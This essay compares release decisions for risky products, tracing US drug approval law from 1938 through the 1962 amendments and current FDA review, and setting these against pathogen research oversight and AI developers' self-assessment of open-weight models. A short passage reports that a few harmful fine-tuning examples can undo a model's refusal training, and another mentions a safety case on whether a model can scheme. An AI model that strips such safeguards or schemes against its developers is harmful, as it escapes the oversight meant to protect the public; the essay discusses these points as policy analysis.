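# Who should weigh the benefits and risks of a release: independent regulators or the developers themselves

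## Three ways of deciding whether a risky product is released

Some products can help many people but also do serious harm, and societies have let different parties decide whether to release them. In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. For experiments that could make a virus or bacterium more dangerous, the public bodies that fund the research have largely made the decision. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. The dispute over AI is whether they should keep that decision or give some or all of it to an independent regulator.

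Under section 355 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a company that has developed a new drug may not market it until the government approves it, however sure the company is of the drug. The company, called the sponsor, must submit full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works, along with the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and, on request, samples. The government then has 180 days, or longer if both sides agree, to approve the application or offer the sponsor a hearing on whether the drug can be approved.

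A company that has just trained an AI model, by contrast, can upload the files of numbers that make up the model (its weights, or parameters) to a public website whenever it judges the time right. Some developers are cautious. The Chinese company Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then widened access, and published the weights last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, holds up this sequence as an example and treats it as one of several options a developer may choose.

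### The terms of the comparison

Both companies face a benefit-risk assessment, which means judging whether the expected good of a release outweighs its expected harm. Because all drugs can have adverse effects, the FDA's guidance *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use on the label, taking into account the uncertainties on both sides. The answer depends heavily on context. A drug that occasionally damages the liver might be approved for a fatal disease with no other treatment but rejected as a preventive for healthy people. For an AI model, the benefits might include letting a hospital run the model on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building, and the risks might include helping someone plan a cyberattack.

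The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence for this judgement, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is poor. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), a study of lawsuits over AI and similar software, describes it as responsibility for raising an issue, producing evidence on it and persuading whoever judges. Drug law puts the burden on the sponsor, and amendments of 1962 extended it to proof that the drug works. The government must refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. An application can therefore fail because a trial was too small to detect heart attacks, as well as because a trial found them. Where a company may release a product at will, the burden falls on whoever objects. A critic who suspects that a model could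 help someone make a weapon has to demonstrate it, usually without the company's test results.

Under self-assessment, the developer, meaning the company or laboratory that trains an AI model, sets the standard, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model. In Tse and colleagues' guide, for example, the developer tests its model and places it in a green, yellow or red zone. Green leads to full publication of the weights, yellow to restricted or staged access, and red to a suspension of the release. The guide defines the zones, but the developer applies them and acts on the result. Law can add requirements without taking over this process. Tse and colleagues point out that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest openly licensed models to evaluate them, attack them in tests and report serious incidents.

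Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. DeepSeek's R1 is open-weight, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude's weights and users send text to a server to receive an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

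Arguments over such models are often about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If several downloadable models already write convincing fraudulent emails, one more adds little. By this argument, a dangerous model is easier to release when similar models are already out, whereas the FDA is less tolerant of a dangerous drug when patients already have safer treatments. The two cases differ because a patient harmed by the new drug could have taken a safer one, while a criminal denied the new model would use an existing one. But existing alternatives also reduce the added benefit of a release, so an assessment that subtracts them only from the risk favors release.

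The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes another weakness of marginal risk, which is that small increases add up. Suppose each new model raises the chance of a serious attack by 5 percent over its predecessor's level. Each increase looks tolerable, but after ten releases the chance is about 63 percent higher than at the start. A developer that considers only its own release will miss this cumulative increase.

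The last term is evidentiary asymmetry, the gap between what the party seeking release knows about its product and what reviewers and the public can see. Cen and colleagues trace it to unequal access to seven things: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. One of their examples is TrueAllele, a program for interpreting DNA evidence. A defendant in California asked for its source code, and the court refused, partly because published studies had already found the program reliable. But the defendant needed the code to challenge those studies. A New Jersey court later examined seven such studies and noted that the program's developer had written six of them. Defendants sought TrueAllele's code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. These cases concerned software already in use, so they are only an analogy for release decisions,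 but any outside reviewer of an AI model could face the same problem.

Drug regulators, too, know less about a product than its developer does. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that a regulator follows a sponsor's trials on roughly the same schedule as the sponsor, though with less precision. This gap in knowledge is wider for AI. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under an international scheme, few of which disclosed their full methods.

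### Six parts of a release decision

A release decision raises at least six separate questions: who must prove the case, who produces the evidence, who sees the raw data, who decides, who can refuse, and what anyone can undo afterwards. In pathogen research, for example, the power to decide is separate from the power to refuse. A public funder decides whether to pay for an experiment, but if it declines, a laboratory with private backing may still go ahead.

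American oversight of high-risk pathogen research is changing. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on why the new White House rules are controversial, reports that an independent board will replace the funding agencies' own review of projects that may involve dangerous gain-of-function work. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties, such as easier spread. Penalties are still limited to the withdrawal of federal money and a ban of up to five years on new federal grants in the life sciences. Extending the rules to privately funded research would require an act of Congress. The table covers both the older practice and the new board.

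| | Drug approval (US) | Funder review of pathogen research (US) | AI self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove | The sponsor | The researchers and their institution | No one, unless the developer's own policy or local law demands it |
| Who produces the evidence | The sponsor | The researchers, in a risk and benefit assessment sent with the grant application | The developer, sometimes with invited testers |
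| Who sees the raw data | The sponsor; the FDA sees full reports | Few data exist yet; reviewers see a plan | The developer; outsiders see what it shares |
| Who decides | The FDA | The funding agency, with an independent board for suspect projects under the 2026 policy | The developer |
| Who can refuse | The FDA, subject to appeal in court | The funder, but only its own money | The developer; usually no outsider before release |
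| What anyone can undo | The government can withdraw or suspend approval | The funder can stop paying; nobody can call back an escaped pathogen | The developer can change or shut off a hosted model, but cannot recall published weights |

In all three columns, the party that wants to go ahead produces most of the evidence. Drug sponsors run their own trials, much as AI developers run their own tests, so the complaint that AI companies "mark their own homework" also applies, up to a point, to drug companies. Unlike AI developers, however, drug sponsors must submit their work to a regulator that can judge it inadequate and keep the product off the market.

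The decisions also come at different stages. The FDA judges a finished product after years of testing. Reviewers of pathogen research have to judge an experiment before anyone has done it, even though the experiment is what would show how dangerous the altered organism will be. An AI developer's position is closer to the drug company's, since the model already exists and the developer can test it before anyone else has a copy.

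### Why published weights raise the stakes

Approval to sell a drug is reversible in practice, as Carpenter and Ezell note, because the government has the power to remove the drug from the market. If later evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, the U.S. Code requires the government to withdraw approval after notice and a hearing. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard to public health. Stopping sales prevents further injuries, though it doesn't undo those the drug has already caused.

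A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has comparable powers. It can watch for misuse, block an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or turn the model off. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights, because each download creates a complete working copy on somebody else's machine. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real obstacle for casual misusers. More determined misusers can get the files from someone who saved them. The developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it.

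The safeguards inside the model are not robust either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid that training. Most users could not do this to a large model, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else. The risk that remains after safeguards, or residual risk, is therefore harder to estimate for published weights than for a hosted model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks spread across borders, so a ban in one country would leave copies in use elsewhere.

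Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional". A company can publish a closed model's weights later if it decides they are safe, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already published. Waiting therefore has a value that it would not have if release were reversible.

Whether a dangerous product can be withdrawn after release can greatly change how much risk is acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that a product will do 1 unit of good a year for ten years if it is safe and 10 units of harm a year if it is dangerous, and that one year of use will reveal which it is. If someone can then withdraw it, a dangerous product does 10 units of harm in total, equal to the good a safe one does over the decade, so release breaks even at a 50 percent chance of danger. If nobody can withdraw it, a dangerous product does 100 units of harm over the decade, and release breaks even at a chance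 of about 9 percent. A product whose estimated chance of danger lies between those figures deserves approval if it can be withdrawn and refusal if it can't.

The calculation does not account for how harm from an old model may fade as defences improve, or grow as people find new uses for it. It also leaves out the people who lose by waiting: researchers who need the weights for their work, speakers of minority languages for whom someone might have adapted the model, and defenders who could have used it to find flaws in their own systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. Irreversibility matters most for models near the frontier of capability, because developers have the least experience with them and cannot correct a mistake later.

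### Independence and authority

Bringing in outside reviewers is not enough by itself, because independence and authority are separate properties. A reviewer is independent if it has no stake in the decision, and it has authority if its refusal stops the release. A reviewer can have either without the other, and most outside review of AI models so far has been independent but has had little or no authority.

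Google DeepMind let outsiders examine its safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a model was incapable of scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that the company write such a case itself, because it takes responsibility for releasing the model. The outsiders can expose a bad argument, but the company still decides whether to release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes closer scrutiny, with assessors working inside a developer and examining systems that outsiders do not normally see. The developer would publish its planned response to an adverse finding, and serious concerns that remained unresolved would go up an agreed chain. This could put strong pressure on the developer, but it would not give the assessors a veto over the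 release.

Research funders have tended to have the opposite problem, with authority over projects but too little independence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) describes itself in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on a draft biosafety policy as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and it also wrote the biosafety rules now under revision. It can end a project by ending the grant, which gives it power over laboratories that depend on public money. But it also exists to get research done, so it is not disinterested, though it may still judge well. The new review board looks like an attempt to add independence. An AI developer assessing its own model is the extreme case, with complete authority over the release and no independence.

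The FDA is meant to have both independence and authority. It does not sell the drugs it reviews, and its refusals are binding. A sponsor can appeal to a federal court, but the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. This authority also affects what evidence firms produce. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime that combines required testing with a regulator's veto. They argue that the two reinforce each other, because a firm that needs approval will run tests it would otherwise have skipped, and will run them the way the regulator wants.

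Even a reviewer with both properties can decide badly if it lacks information. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways this might happen with AI. A regulator might know about a laboratory but not all of its tests, or might not know that the laboratory exists. It might also approve a model with full information but never see a version that someone else modifies. Regulators should expect such unseen versions of models with open weights, because strangers can keep making them for as long as copies exist.

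## How the 1962 drug law put the burden of proof on manufacturers

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without asking the government first. A 1906 law let the government prosecute the makers of adulterated or mislabelled drugs and seize the goods, but only once the drugs were on sale, and it did not require anyone to test a drug beforehand. AI developers today are closer to this position than to that of drug companies under the 1938 or 1962 laws.

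In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody had tested the mixture on animals. More than 100 people died, many of them children. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the medicine contained exactly what Massengill said it did, and the company broke the law only by calling it an "elixir", a word the rules reserved for drugs containing alcohol.

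### The 1938 Act

After the public outcry, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. It required a company to file an application with the FDA, including its safety tests, before selling a new drug. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the agency intervened, though the agency could extend the wait to 180 days to study it. To refuse an application, the FDA had to notify the company, offer it a hearing and make a finding against the drug.

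It is not obvious who bore the burden of proof under this law, because on paper the company had to show that its drug was safe, but the drug went on sale unless the FDA acted in time. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973) that the FDA could refuse an application if the company had not shown its drug to be safe, or if the existing evidence did not settle the question. The court described a typical application as about 30 volumes of data, a stack 10 to 12 feet high. If the reviewer did not finish reading it in time, or suspected a problem but could not yet support the suspicion, the drug went on sale.

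The Act also dealt only with safety, so an FDA reviewer who thought a drug was safe but ineffective had to allow it to be sold. Between 1938 and 1962 the agency allowed 9,457 applications to take effect, and companies sold thousands of similar or identical products without applying, relying on the original drug's clearance.

### Kefauver, Kelsey and thalidomide

The next change in the law began in December 1959, when a Senate subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, under Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, opened an investigation of the drug industry that initially focused on prices. Witnesses were soon discussing advertising as much as prices. In *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch*, a case about the resulting law, Chief Judge Phillips (1970) summarized some of this history. Physicians testified that they could not keep up with the 400 new drugs that companies introduced each year,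 and the hearings indicated that manufacturers were spending about $5,000 a year per physician on sales visits, samples and other promotion.

Kefauver and four other senators used this testimony to argue that a safe but ineffective drug can injure patients, because a doctor usually prescribes it in place of an older drug that works. In their view, a regulator that checks only whether a drug is toxic misses this harm.

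Kefauver and Senator Philip Hart introduced a bill in April 1961. Its price controls did not survive, according to the FDA poster *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The future of the rest of the bill was uncertain for more than a year, until thalidomide changed its prospects.

Thalidomide was a sedative sold in Germany, Britain and many other countries, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She thought the evidence of safety was weak. The sixty-day review period applied only to complete applications, so she told Merrell that its application was incomplete and asked for more data. Merrell sent more, which restarted the sixty days, and she found the new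 version incomplete too. Early in 1961 she read a British report of nerve damage in long-term users, and she later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. By the end of that year it was clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and according to Global Health NOW, Merrell withdrew the application.

Kelsey kept the drug off the market under the old law, but she had to work around the law's default. A more accommodating reviewer could have accepted the file as complete, and the drug would then have gone on sale without anyone at the FDA deciding it was safe.

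Some Americans still received thalidomide despite her refusal. Companies could, with little supervision, send unapproved drugs to doctors to try on their patients, and Merrell had supplied more than a thousand doctors. The FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects linked to the drug in the United States and started a nationwide effort to recover the remaining tablets.

In July 1962 Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story under a headline that called her a heroine. The Senate Judiciary Committee sent Kefauver's bill to the floor that week, then reconsidered it as news of the birth defects spread and recommended further amendments on August 20. The Senate passed the bill three days later without a dissenting vote, and it became law on October 10.

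The 1962 law's requirement that manufacturers prove effectiveness probably would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. The drug was dangerous, and the FDA could already refuse dangerous drugs. The effectiveness rule came out of Kefauver's hearings, and the thalidomide scandal won the law enough votes to pass. The parts of the law that did address the scandal were the end of automatic clearance and the new controls on human trials.

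### What the amendments changed

The Kefauver-Harris amendments are named for Kefauver and for Oren Harris, who led the bill in the House. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. A drug was effective if it did what its label claimed under the conditions of use stated there. A company that had shown its drug worked against bronchitis therefore still had to prove that it worked against pneumonia before the label could claim so.

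Congress required "substantial evidence" that a drug would have its claimed effect. In law, the phrase usually means less than a preponderance, or greater weight, of the evidence, and the Supreme Court noted that Congress had substituted it for "preponderance". But the statute defined the phrase by the kind of evidence rather than the amount. The evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts, and such experts had to be able to conclude fairly from it that the drug would work as claimed. One sound trial might give a company an argument, but letters from satisfied doctors would not, however many it had.

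The FDA did not issue regulations defining a well-controlled investigation until 1969. A federal court in Delaware blocked them because the agency had not followed the proper notice procedure, and the FDA reissued them in May 1970. The regulations required a written plan with a clear objective, a way of assigning patients to groups that minimised bias, and groups that were comparable in matters such as age and severity of disease. Investigators had to compare the drug with no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment or, in some circumstances, the known course of the disease. Uncontrolled studies could serve only as supporting evidence, and the agency would not consider isolated case reports.

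The amendments also replaced automatic clearance with the rule used today. The FDA has 180 days to respond, but a company can no longer sell a drug just because the agency hasn't responded.

Before testing a drug on people, a company also had to give the FDA the results of its earlier tests, and the doctors running the trial had to get their patients' consent unless they thought this was not feasible or not in the patient's interest. These rules closed the route by which thalidomide had reached American patients. After approval, according to an FDA history, companies had to report adverse reactions to the agency, and their advertisements in medical journals had to give the risks along with the benefits.

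The law's requirements made new drugs slower and more expensive to develop, and the economist Sam Peltzman later argued that patients lost more from the drugs that never reached the market than they gained from the law.

### One application under both rules

Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, a small drug company, took the same product through both systems. In the early 1950s it applied to sell Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened and repeated miscarriage, and menstrual pain. The FDA told the company that its studies were not well enough controlled to justify these claims, and urged it not to promote the drug for miscarriage. The agency then let the application take effect, because under the 1938 Act it could judge only safety.

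If the reviewer had taken no action on the file instead, Hynson could still have started selling Lutrexin on the sixtieth day. To prevent that, the FDA would have had to build a case about safety and defend it at a hearing. Its actual objection, that nobody knew whether the drug worked, would not have counted.

If Hynson had first filed the same papers in 1963 and the FDA had left them unread, the agency would have missed its 180-day deadline and Hynson could have complained, but Lutrexin would have stayed off the market. If the reviewer had read them and again found the studies poorly controlled, the FDA would have had to refuse the drug. It would not have needed to show, or even believe, that Lutrexin failed to prevent miscarriages.

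Lutrexin is the same drug under both rules, and nobody knows whether it works. Under the old rule, the women taking it bore the risk that it was useless. The new rule first affects the company, which loses sales until it runs a proper trial, though any women the drug would have helped also go without it in the meantime. Only the company can do much to find out whether the drug works, which is a good reason to give it the burden of proof.

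The default also determines who gains from delay. Before 1962, a company had little reason to help a slow reviewer understand its file, because the drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object in time. Afterwards, the company had a strong reason to answer questions quickly, but the agency could now take too long to decide without the drug reaching the market.

### Reviewing the drugs already on sale

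The new rules also covered about 4,000 drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 and that were still on the market. Their makers had never had to prove that the drugs worked. Congress gave the makers two years to assemble substantial evidence, after which the FDA could withdraw approval. The agency could not review so many products alone, so in 1966 its new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences for help.

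The academy set up the Drug Efficacy Study. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, 180 specialists sat on thirty panels, each covering a category of drugs. They drew on the manufacturer's brief, further evidence they requested from the manufacturer, the FDA's files and the medical literature they knew of. They rated each claim for a drug separately, on a scale from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective".

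Manufacturers had a fair but hurried chance to make their case. In July 1966 the FDA gave them 60 days to submit their labels, the five to ten most relevant published references and any unpublished data (National Academy of Sciences, *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*). The panels were hurried too. *Cardiovascular Drugs* (1970), an editorial in the heart journal *Circulation*, reported that two panels had shared about 300 products. Across the whole study, the average panel of six people had about 550 claims to judge.

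The panels evaluated about 16,500 claims and found that 70 percent lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. They found only 434 drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. That is about 11 percent of the Supreme Court's figure of 4,000 drugs, or 13 percent of the "more than 3,400" given in the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. The academy judged the quality of the evidence "poor", according to a federal regulation that summarises its final report.

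These figures do not mean that 70 percent of the claims were false, because a drug could work and still fail if nobody had run a controlled trial of it, and no law had required one before 1962. But some of these products had been on sale for more than twenty years, and their makers had been invited to send their best evidence. Most companies had evidently settled for very little evidence of benefit when they could decide how much was enough.

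The study also led the FDA to use outside expert panels regularly, according to *Fifty Years of Expert Advice* (Schwartz, 2016).

### Panalba and the courts

The manufacturers' best argument was that doctors had already tested these drugs by using them, and the Upjohn Company had an unusually strong version of it. Upjohn's Panalba capsule combined the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin. Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, reported that five of the panels had reviewed about 40 fixed-combination products of this type. The FDA had certified Panalba as safe and effective in 1956. By Upjohn's count, 23,000 physicians regularly prescribed its Panalba products, and patients had received more than 750 million doses. Panalba products and some related combinations brought in over $30 million a year, more than 12 percent of the company's drug sales.

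The thirty experts on the relevant panels unanimously judged the drugs ineffective as fixed combinations. They objected that nobody had shown that the second antibiotic added anything, while novobiocin, the second antibiotic in Panalba, often caused rashes and liver trouble. Patients taking Panalba therefore ran an extra risk for no demonstrated benefit over tetracycline alone.

Upjohn answered with 54 documents. The FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, found only three partly controlled studies among them, and one of those shows why the agency cared so much about controls. It compared an Upjohn combination with plain tetracycline in 143 patients with bronchitis, but its table included only 123. Three of the 63 patients on tetracycline were having their first attack, compared with 9 of the 60 on the combination. First attacks probably clear up more easily than chronic bronchitis, so the combination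 could have looked better even if novobiocin did nothing. A doctor prescribing Panalba could not have noticed such a bias, and 750 million doses would not have removed it.

Upjohn told the FDA that a proper trial would take about two years. Ley replied that the law had required this evidence since 1962, and in September 1969 he revoked the certificates without granting a full hearing. Upjohn appealed to the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit and lost in March 1970. Judge Phillips held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not by themselves substantial evidence. The court also held that a company had no right to a full hearing unless it first showed that it had controlled studies to present. Upjohn wanted to cross-examine the panel members, but that would not have supplied the missing studies.

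The same issue reached the Supreme Court with Lutrexin. The panel had found Hynson's claims inappropriate or unwarranted without further documentation, and the FDA had withdrawn approval without a hearing. In 1973 the court endorsed the agency's general approach. It agreed that Congress had regarded doctors' impressions as unreliable, even when sincerely held, and that the FDA could deny a hearing when the company offered no controlled study. The manufacturer therefore had to show that there was something to try, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the party seeking judgment without a trial has to show that there isn't. The court also let the FDA handle a drug and all its copies in one proceeding, since otherwise one company would have had to stop selling while its competitors continued.

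Hynson nevertheless won its hearing. The Fourth Circuit had ruled in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) that the company was entitled to one, and a majority of the justices agreed that it had submitted enough evidence for a hearing. Justice Lewis Powell went further and doubted whether the FDA's strict rules on hearings were lawful. Lutrexin had been in use for two decades and was supported by clinical data and qualified experts, and Powell warned that an agency eager to remove worthless drugs could also remove useful ones. His objection has some force, because the lack of a trial is weaker evidence against an old drug than a failed trial, and no company could expect to earn enough from some old drugs to pay for a trial.

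But the old drugs had a large advantage because they stayed on sale during disputes. The academy's verdict on Panalba became public in December 1968, and Upjohn was still fighting the FDA's order fifteen months later, when sales of the disputed drugs were worth about $2.5 million a month. Lutrexin's makers had learned in the early 1950s that their studies were inadequate, yet in June 1973 the FDA still had to hold a hearing before it could withdraw the drug. The 1962 law had made manufacturers responsible for the evidence on both old and new drugs, but the FDA still had to act first against the old ones, as it had under the 1938 Act. The agency eventually removed or relabeled thousands of products. As late as 2022, it reported that a few of these cases were still open and that the drugs involved could stay on the market until the proceedings ended.

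## How the FDA reviews and refuses a drug today

A company with a new drug now deals with the FDA for years before it asks to sell it. Suppose a company has a pill for chronic heart failure that has worked in animals. Before giving it to people, the company must file an investigational new drug application with the animal results, an account of how it makes the pill and a plan for the first trial. It can start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". Trials can therefore still go ahead by default if the FDA doesn't object, although Congress abolished that default for sales in 1962. The default is easier to defend for trials, because a first trial exposes only a few dozen people, under close supervision, and the FDA can halt it.

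The FDA's drug center received more than 3,000 of these applications in 2025, according to the agency's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). To speed up this step, the FDA proposed in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that companies prepare the applications with academic medical centers or contract research firms and submit them in parts. It also estimated that companies could save 6 to 12 months by no longer producing manufacturing data that a first trial doesn't need. The agency formally launched the pilot program in September, Wu (2026) reported in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*.

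Human testing usually has three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the pill so researchers can learn which doses are tolerable. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs of benefit and choose a dose. Phase 3 compares the pill with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Regulators use the term "pivotal trials" for those meant to prove that a drug works, which are usually in phase 3.

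Before phase 3, the company meets the FDA to discuss which patients to enrol, what to compare the pill with, which outcome to measure and how to analyse the results. The FDA's draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026) advises companies to present their approach no later than this meeting. In one of its examples, patients who notice a drug's effects can guess that they are taking it, and the distance they walk in six minutes may then reflect their hopes as well as the drug. Deaths and hospital admissions would therefore be safer measures for a heart failure pill with noticeable effects. The company must also specify its main analysis in advance so that it can't pick the most flattering outcome afterwards, though the FDA doesn't promise approval in return.

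### One pivotal trial or two

Since 1997 the law has let the FDA accept one sound trial plus confirmatory evidence, but the agency traditionally looked for two trials outside fields such as cancer. In February 2026, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would be the new default. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its center for biologics, which covers products such as vaccines. They say confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies, or results in a related disease.

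At the usual statistical threshold, a single trial of a useless drug will favor the drug by chance 250 times in 10,000. Two independent trials will both favor it about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025).

A second pivotal trial matters more when fewer of the drugs being tested work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten and wrongly passes a useless one 2.5 percent of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones succeed, so a fifth of the successes are mistakes. A second trial would cut that share to under 1 percent but would also reject another 9 working drugs. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, a single trial keeps the share of mistakes below 3 percent.

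Prasad and Makary think modern drug development is closer to the second case, because companies often understand a drug's mechanism and can measure its biological effects early. They don't estimate the proportion, though their argument depends on it. They are more convincing when they point out that two trials with a poor comparison treatment can mislead as easily as one. They also note that a pivotal trial may cost $30 million to $150 million, and they expect reviewers to examine a single trial more closely.

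The June draft is stricter than the announcement sounded. The FDA generally expects either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong confirmatory evidence, typically from good trials in a related disease or of similar drugs. Where scientists poorly understand the disease and the drug's mechanism, the agency may not accept a single trial that meets only the usual threshold. In *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins nonetheless reads the draft as making one trial the default. Former FDA officials interviewed for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. In practice, the shift began much earlier. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017, new drugs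 were most often approved on the basis of one study.

### From the file to the decision

After the pivotal trial, the company submits its application. The FDA first checks whether the application is fit to review, and sometimes sends a letter refusing to start. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) examined 103 of these letters and classed 84.5 percent of the 644 reasons for refusal as scientific deficiencies.

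If the FDA accepts the file, physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists each review part of it. The company supplies data on each patient as well as its own summary, so the agency's statisticians can rerun the main analysis and change its assumptions, which they could not do with averages alone. Suppose the company reports that 200 of 1,000 patients on the heart failure pill died or went into hospital, compared with 250 of 1,000 on a placebo. This apparently clear success could depend on how the company counted patients who dropped out. Suppose 100 patients on the pill and 40 on the placebo did so, and the company counted them all as alive and out of hospital. If half of them in fact died or went into hospital, the totals become 250 and 270, a difference that chance could easily explain.

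Inspectors meanwhile visit some of the hospitals that ran the trial and compare their patient records with the data in the application. They may also inspect the factory, because the FDA won't approve a pill that the company can't make reliably, however good the trial was. On a difficult application, the FDA may ask an advisory committee of outside experts for advice. The committee hears from the company and the agency, usually in public, and then votes, but the agency doesn't have to follow the vote. An FDA office or division director makes the final decision, according to Citeline's *FDA Looking To Patient Advocates To Answer Benefit-Risk Questions*. The agency accepts review deadlines in return for company fees, and in fiscal 2025 the median time to approval was 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones.

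### The benefit-risk framework

To explain the decision, FDA reviewers fill in a grid with four rows and two columns. Two rows describe the medical setting and two describe the drug. Clinical Leader (2022) gives the column headings as "Evidence and Uncertainties" and "Conclusions and Reasons". For the heart failure pill, if its result survived the statisticians' checks, a simplified version might look like this:

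| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Heart failure shortens life and leaves many patients breathless; its course varies | Patients may reasonably accept substantial side effects |
| Current treatment options | Several drugs prolong life, but some patients get worse while taking them | Those patients need something else |
| Benefit | Fewer deaths and hospital admissions in one trial of 2,000 people; few patients over 80; two years of follow-up | The benefit is worthwhile, though it may not last |
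| Risk and risk management | Kidney damage in 2 percent of patients; too few patients to reveal rare harms | Acceptable with regular kidney tests, a warning on the label and a further study |

The reviewer then writes an overall conclusion. RAPS's *FDA draft guidance outlines criteria* notes that the FDA regards the company's application as a critical source for the assessment. The first two rows also need other sources. Citeline reported that many reviewers didn't know enough about how a new treatment would fit into existing care, and that the agency was turning to patient advocates for help.

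The grid assumes the drug has a defined medical use. It has no formula for weighing the rows against each other, so two reviewers could agree on everything in the evidence column and still disagree about whether to approve the drug. But the grid does make it easier to see where they disagree.

### Complete response letters

If the FDA decides not to approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the specific deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them, according to the FDA's *Complete Response Letters*. The company can run another trial, repair its factory or reanalyse its data, and then resubmit.

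The FDA often refuses drug applications in the first round of review. For applications received in fiscal 2024, its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives preliminary first-round approval rates of 76 percent for priority applications and 68 percent for standard ones. The rate for standard applications was 50 percent in fiscal 2020. The report is inconsistent about whether these are percentages of all applications filed or only of those eventually approved. If they cover only approved drugs, the true refusal rate is higher.

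Some refused drugs are later approved. Of the 46 novel drugs that the FDA approved in 2025, it approved 39 in the first round of review and seven after at least one more. That year its drug center sent 19 complete response letters about 18 novel drugs. These counts don't measure the share of refused drugs that ever reach patients, because a company may resubmit years later or give up.

### What companies told the public

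Until recently the FDA generally kept the letters for unapproved drugs confidential, so the public depended on the company's account of why the agency had refused a drug. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, and colleagues compared the letters with companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015). They took all 61 applications to which the drug center first responded with a refusal letter between August 2008 and June 2013, and looked for press releases on company websites and through search engines (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015). They then split the letters and press releases into statements, sorted these into 64 topics and checked which ones matched.

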